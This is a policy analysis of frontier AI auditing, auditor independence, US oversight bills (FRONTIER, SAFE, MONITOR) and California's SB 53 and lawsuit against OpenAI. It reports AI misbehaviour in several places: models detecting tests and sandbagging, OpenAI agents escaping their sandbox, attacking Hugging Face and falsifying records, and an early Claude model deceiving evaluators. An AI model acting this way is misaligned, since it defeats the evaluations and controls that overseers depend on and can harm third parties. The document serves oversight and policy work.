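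Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But their losses are capped at the policy limit, while a catastrophe could cost far more. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to work better for failures in everyday use than for the deeper uncertainties of frontier development. A levy or a regulator's fund is closer to what worked in Gujarat, though making every developer contribute would probably require a law.

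Another safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get almost 17 percent from each. It would have to find other clients, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

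People also move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it, and a former employee may trust old colleagues too readily. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, but concede that long ones could leave too few experts to do the work. They would let recent employees help with a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company, a rule that would exclude many of the field's experts from that role.

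### Publication and liability

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, and an arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic, by contrast, can insist on some redactions to METR's work. An outside arbitrator would matter most when the redacted evidence supports the auditor's main conclusion.

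A published result can also go out of date within weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when they change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

Liability can make auditors more careful, but too much could drive them away. A developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and a small nonprofit auditor might decline to audit the riskiest models, where an outside opinion is most useful. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm the audit should have caught.

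### Licences and competition

AVERI proposes an "auditor of auditors" to deal with weak auditors, modelled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created. This nonprofit would set standards subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could pay more than government does, which would help it recruit people who could otherwise work for developers. A significant part of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries to reduce the risk of capture.

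Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, trusts competition more. It has promoted independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by government, and supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would create them. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. He wants the law to set one public standard, requiring companies to adequately control catastrophic risk, and to let licensed verifiers compete to find better ways of checking that they do. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

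A good reason to let methods compete is that a single official method could miss a danger that another would find. But verifiers may compete on leniency as well as quality if developers can choose among them. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the old system gave auditors an incentive to build "a reputation for leniency" and rewarded those who cut costs by skipping measurements.

Fathom relies on the threat of revocation to prevent this. Gujarat's regulator could also ban dishonest auditors, but the threat did little while nobody was checking their readings. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. The government would need earlier evidence, such as repeat audits and reports of near misses. Fathom wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

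Auditors can also benefit from a reputation for strictness. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals might pay extra for a verifier that its customers trust, but one that only needs to satisfy the law has no such reason.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by licensing several verifiers and assigning them to developers at random. The verifiers could still develop rival methods, but they would compete to keep their licences rather than to please clients. Random assignment would prevent developers from picking the most lenient verifier, but also from picking the one with the best methods.

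### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Even an independent auditor has to know how to test a frontier model, and few people do. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on frontier safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink this pool further, because many people with the right skills have worked for a developer.

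The Illinois law has made the shortage more pressing. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the law describes a profession "that does not exist". *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that three industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the audit requirement premature for the same reason. The center considers this argument weak because developers have until 2028 to comply, and the requirement gives firms a reason they would otherwise lack to train auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and having specialists work under a larger firm that takes responsibility for the whole audit.

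More staff would still need a standard to measure companies against. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, promotes a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as evaluators' conflicts of interest, their access and any limits on what they can publish. Rules like these make a test more trustworthy, but they do not set how much risk is acceptable.

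Without an agreed limit, leniency is also harder to prove. In Gujarat, a back-check could show that an auditor had reported a plant as clean when its pollution was over the limit. An AI auditor that calls weak safeguards "adequate" can usually defend this as a professional judgment. But if the rules were very precise, companies could train their models to pass the specified tests without making the models safer.

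### Models that recognise tests

Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this kind of difficulty the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an official emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. An auditor therefore cannot rule it out just because the company is honest.

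A model that detects signs that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, and the auditor will then underestimate what the model can do. Paying the auditor from a common fund doesn't solve either problem.

The UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The testers therefore had very few cases in which they could assume the model believed the situation was real. The finding does not show that the model changed its behaviour or that it would act badly elsewhere.

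The problem affects government testers as much as private ones. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in AI could weaken audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Auditors can rely less on staged tests by studying records of a model's ordinary work, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested, or by examining its internal workings. Both methods need the kind of access in AVERI's higher levels, so even an independent auditor can use neither if the company offers only a test account.

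## The oversight bills before Congress

A federal law could decide who appoints and pays an auditor and what the auditor may examine. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, but Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who assesses a model, what standard it has to meet and whether the company must wait for approval.

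### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. They introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

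The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
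| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | All of the above, plus a safety framework, an annual audit, registration and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

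Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said this would focus the rules on a handful of companies and spare startups. But a developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an audit.

The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models came to need less computing power.

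### Auditors and verifiers

The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The developer chooses an auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Unlike in Illinois, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a company to pass with vague promises.

An IVO has the broader job of judging whether the company's framework, management and safeguards control catastrophic risk well enough. It examines models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells, and it can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It reports at least every six months, to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hold back a bad report. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether those fixes are enough.

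The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from. But the developer would still pick its own IVO, and the bill doesn't stop it from paying the IVO directly. Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false reports under this arrangement.

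Two provisions would make leniency riskier than it was in Gujarat. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did the assessment, it would work much like a back-check. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that was ignored.

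Another provision weakens a licensed IVO's incentive to be careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The bill gives no such protection to the company that built the model.

A company also faces no stated penalty for ignoring an IVO's advice. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for responding that it will do nothing. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill does not make clear whether the developer or the IVO would have to act. Fathom wants the bill to close this gap more than any other.

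### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must decide whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The simplest way to apply this test is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and there is a 1 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes easily.

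Now suppose that an extra safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent, reducing the expected loss by $45 billion. The safeguard would plainly be worth buying, but the bill would not require it. The bill's test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, and this model has already passed. A test that compared the benefits of further precautions with their cost would require the safeguard.

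The numbers are also much less certain than the example suggests, and the developer, which knows most about a model's likely benefits, has a strong reason to exaggerate them. A more useful model would also be allowed to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk gained little from it.

Weighing benefits against risks is still a reasonable starting point, since a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model. Drug regulators make a similar comparison when they approve a medicine, but the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, and clinical trials provide evidence of both.

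### An emergency order, step by step

Under the bill, the government could force a company to act only if a catastrophe was imminent. It sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as the three state laws.

Suppose a developer has $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over 36 months, which puts it in the top tier and requires it to have an IVO. On 1 June 2028, the IVO concludes that one of the developer's internal models is about to escape its control and could attack power stations.

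1. The IVO must tell the commerce secretary as soon as practicable, and by 4 June at the latest, because the bill allows no more than 72 hours.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order on 5 June that suspends use of the model. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
3. The company has ten days, until 15 June, to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
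4. The provisional order ends on 20 July, after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it or it has ended sooner.
5. A final order needs a written finding that the risk is imminent. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

The schedule is tight for the government as well. If the company waits until the tenth day to ask for a hearing and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

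The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation for each day. If the company ignored the provisional order for all 45 days, it could owe $450 million per violation, more than a fifth of its average annual revenue. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. A court could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but the company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

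A developer with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would be in the middle tier. It would need an annual audit but no IVO, so no outside assessor would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have to learn of the danger from an incident report, a whistleblower or the company's own summaries.

The emergency power would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which fell far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model.

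The bill would also limit the president. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Unlike the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the procedure would require reasons, time limits and a hearing. But a future administration might avoid it by citing another reason for a restriction, such as ordinary export policy.

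### The price in state law

In return for these federal duties, the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers.

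The June draft would have preempted state laws on more subjects than the July version, but only for three years, whereas the July version's preemption has no expiry date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

Its timing is also a problem. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but the under secretary would get 180 days to set up an incident reporting system, and developers would get a year before their first audit. For the first six months, developers might have no duty to report incidents to anyone.

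### Trahan's revision

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. Under the revision, federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision would also guarantee evaluators' access, let the government assign evaluators to developers, and allow officials to order corrections.

These changes address the July bill's main weaknesses. A company could no longer choose a lenient verifier, and the government would not have to wait for an imminent catastrophe before requiring a fix. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

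Obernolte has not signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking. The revision drops the single national standard, which was a large part of the July bill's appeal to Republicans and industry. Hashim and colleagues point out that FRONTIER is still the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Government evaluators or government approval

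Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. A discussion draft followed in early December. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

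SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew, or how much computing power and other resources went into them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo had asked the Senate in September for a similar limit, though his was a fixed cut in research computing.

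Jacobs presented the bill as a minimum standard that states could build on, and said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy emphasised that the bill would provide an outside check on companies' work and let Utah write its own safeguards.

Government evaluators would not depend on developers for fees or repeat business. But the approach would need far more staff than CAISI has on its budget of about $10 million. The June draft would have given the centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

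Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. It leaves the testing to private verifiers but requires government approval before release. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

A slow regulator leaves dangerous models in use if it relies on emergency powers, but makes the public wait longer for safe models if it must approve them before release. MONITOR's approval requirement therefore suits a world in which many new models are dangerous and mistakes are hard to reverse.

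Approval before release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the earlier warning signs, which gives SAFE an advantage in this case.

| | FRONTIER, July | Trahan's revision | SAFE draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Companies, subject to federal minimum requirements and the benefit-and-risk test | No binding federal safety standards | The government | The new regulator |
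| Who chooses the assessor? | The company, from licensed IVOs | The government | The government | Unclear, though the assessor is a private verifier |
| Who pays? | Probably the company | Unclear | The government, for its own evaluators | Unclear |
| What may the assessor see? | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Guaranteed access | Models before release or internal use, from inside the company | Unclear |
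| Who reads the findings? | The Commerce and Justice Departments in full; the public with redactions | The government, with more incident reporting than in July | The Commerce Department | The regulator, which needs them to decide on approval |
| Who can compel a correction? | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Officials, through corrective orders | The commerce secretary, by blocking a model | The regulator, by withholding approval |

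### Other bills

Members of Congress have proposed several narrower bills and two that go much further. The table draws on Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

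| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Require a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran | Require reports of breaches and incidents to the Commerce Department |
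| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler | Have NIST write standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new department sets safety rules |
| National AI Charter Act, a framework without bill text | Pramila Jayapal (Democrat) | Require a federal charter to operate, which Congress itself would approve for companies worth $1 billion or more |

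Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make the voluntary review in President Trump's June order mandatory and extend it beyond hacking to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. That exception protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

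The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's account shows that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not have applied to that attack.

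### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June that combined assessments by private firms, a role for CAISI in clearing models for government purchase, and liability for severe harms without blanket protection for companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a weakness in each part. The purchasing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Private assessors would have to build an industry from scratch, whereas a government body might assess about five frontier laboratories faster and more independently. The blueprint offered only a single principle on liability and left the difficult drafting to others.

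On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The same day, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face breach, so the company had a reason to show it favoured regulation.

Anthropic wrote a bill and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. It would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model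 escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The comparison with FRONTIER is well supported. Both bills would leave the government one main way to stop a model, but FRONTIER would let the secretary act first and defend the order later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use while the government made its case in court.

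A judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But Anthropic was proposing limits on a power that the government had used against it in June, and its evaluators would need no licence. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would revise it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Its reply did not address the criticism of the court procedure.

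By 30 November, Dario Amodei was asking for much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he outlined a law that would require risk assessments before training, mandate independent tests, let the government block unsafe models and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposed a pause, and Casar answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

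The outline is closer to SAFE than to the bill Anthropic was circulating six weeks earlier. Legislators will learn how firmly the company holds this position when it comments on actual bill text.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House after the November elections, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills and local construction than about frontier models.

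Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even with a majority, Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. The podcaster Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is achievable and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have pushed for action. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour.

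Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But in December 2025 he asked Congress for a single national standard, and the July version of FRONTIER would have nearly provided one for frontier risks. The newer bills let states go further, which makes them better for oversight but probably harder for him to sign.

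Some Republicans want safeguards anyway. Maloy is a sponsor of SAFE, and Moran has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with rules that still let America move fast. Kyler also reports that John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, has been negotiating a national safety framework with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If so, Cruz has become more open to safeguards since May 2025, when he attacked audits and risk assessments at his own hearing.

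Democrats also disagree about which committee should write the law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft covered so many subjects that it could have gone to up to eight House committees. Its drafters split it up, but none of the bills that the Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor by mid-September. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead.

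A select committee on AI could bring these subjects together. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, declined to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but Chuck Schumer, who beat him in the Democratic leadership election on 1 December, has not taken a position.

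Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. He will have more influence afterwards, when he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He is also drafting a bill on testing and audits, and has said he would reject federal standards that bar states from setting stricter ones. Wiblin expects more support for modest measures, such as incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches, than for a full safety law. Congress could also attach these modest measures to legislation it has to pass.

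SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. The government would need some of that time to write standards and hire evaluators. FRONTIER's verifiers would probably take about as long to start, because the July bill allows 180 days for licensing rules and a further year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence.

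If Trump signed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month his term ends. On the forecast Kokotajlo gave the Senate, companies are as likely as not to have automated AI research by then. If they have, the rules meant to keep people in charge of that research would take effect too late.

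## What oversight has changed so far

The bills before Congress have changed nothing yet. The oversight already operating comes mainly from California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and from outsiders who test and grade the developers.

### What companies published

The leading US developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

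SB 53 made these documents enforceable. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a developer must also review its framework every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that law played a part, but it does not separate California's effect from the EU's.

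A fuller framework can still be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for readers to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers then used would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Vagueness matters more under SB 53, because a company can hardly violate a commitment that requires nothing specific. The scores predate SB 53, so they are only a baseline for judging whether the law has made frameworks more precise.

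Developers send much of the other information only to the state. Large developers give the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The first anonymised totals of incident reports are due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

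ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to find out.

### The first tests of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public allegation of a breach. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the group accused OpenAI of violating its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known in this or any other case.

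At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the July breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

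That exclusion is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It covers deception only in tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the agents' falsified records might have counted as an incident. But METR and Redwood Research did not describe those records until 26 August, after Snow had spoken. The office did not publicly change its view. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

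The public therefore learned of the breach from the two companies involved. The escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers that reported nothing may have had no incidents or kept them secret.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress when he said so and had reason to defend his first bill. But SB 1047 would have required outside audits from 2026, and an auditor might have asked about OpenAI's test environments before July.

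### California's lawsuit

The biggest disclosure about such incidents came from an investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, OpenAI had described only a handful of incidents in public.

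Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, uses the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of all kinds. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has revealed. The state's complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

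SB 53 may have helped indirectly, by giving California's justice department more staff to take on frontier developers under any law. The department sought $4.3 million to carry out its duties under SB 53, according to GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was also building an AI accountability programme by February.

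The state is already considering stronger rules. On 18 November it recommended legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and says that California must still make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Several contributors to the report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Governor Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, an adviser to the project is at OpenAI, and one of the writers works for the office that receives incident reports.

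### Two scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers twice a year. If publicity improves companies' behaviour, their grades should rise over time. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Each expert graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged these grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

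| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded |

Only Meta improved, and four companies fell. The comparison is rough because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The index also covers events only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach.

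Other limits come from who does the grading. The experts choose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53, and the index grades companies partly on their engagement with safety laws. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

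Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable replacement. SB 53 still allows a company to loosen its safety framework as long as it publishes and explains the change.

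*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and use. It does not measure safety. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from new indicators and a different set of companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that takes part can point to information the researchers might miss.

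Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes from the wide spread in the index's scores that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The index came out in December 2025, so it cannot show whether SB 53 has changed those incentives.

### Outside findings that changed a product

The best evidence that outside testing changes conduct comes from particular models. The companies themselves published the first four cases below, in 2025.

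| Who found the problem | What they found | What happened next | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | An early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it | Anthropic said it fixed the problem, and released a later version | Apollo's advice, but not the early version |
| The US testing centre, CAISI | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | OpenAI's description of the flaws |
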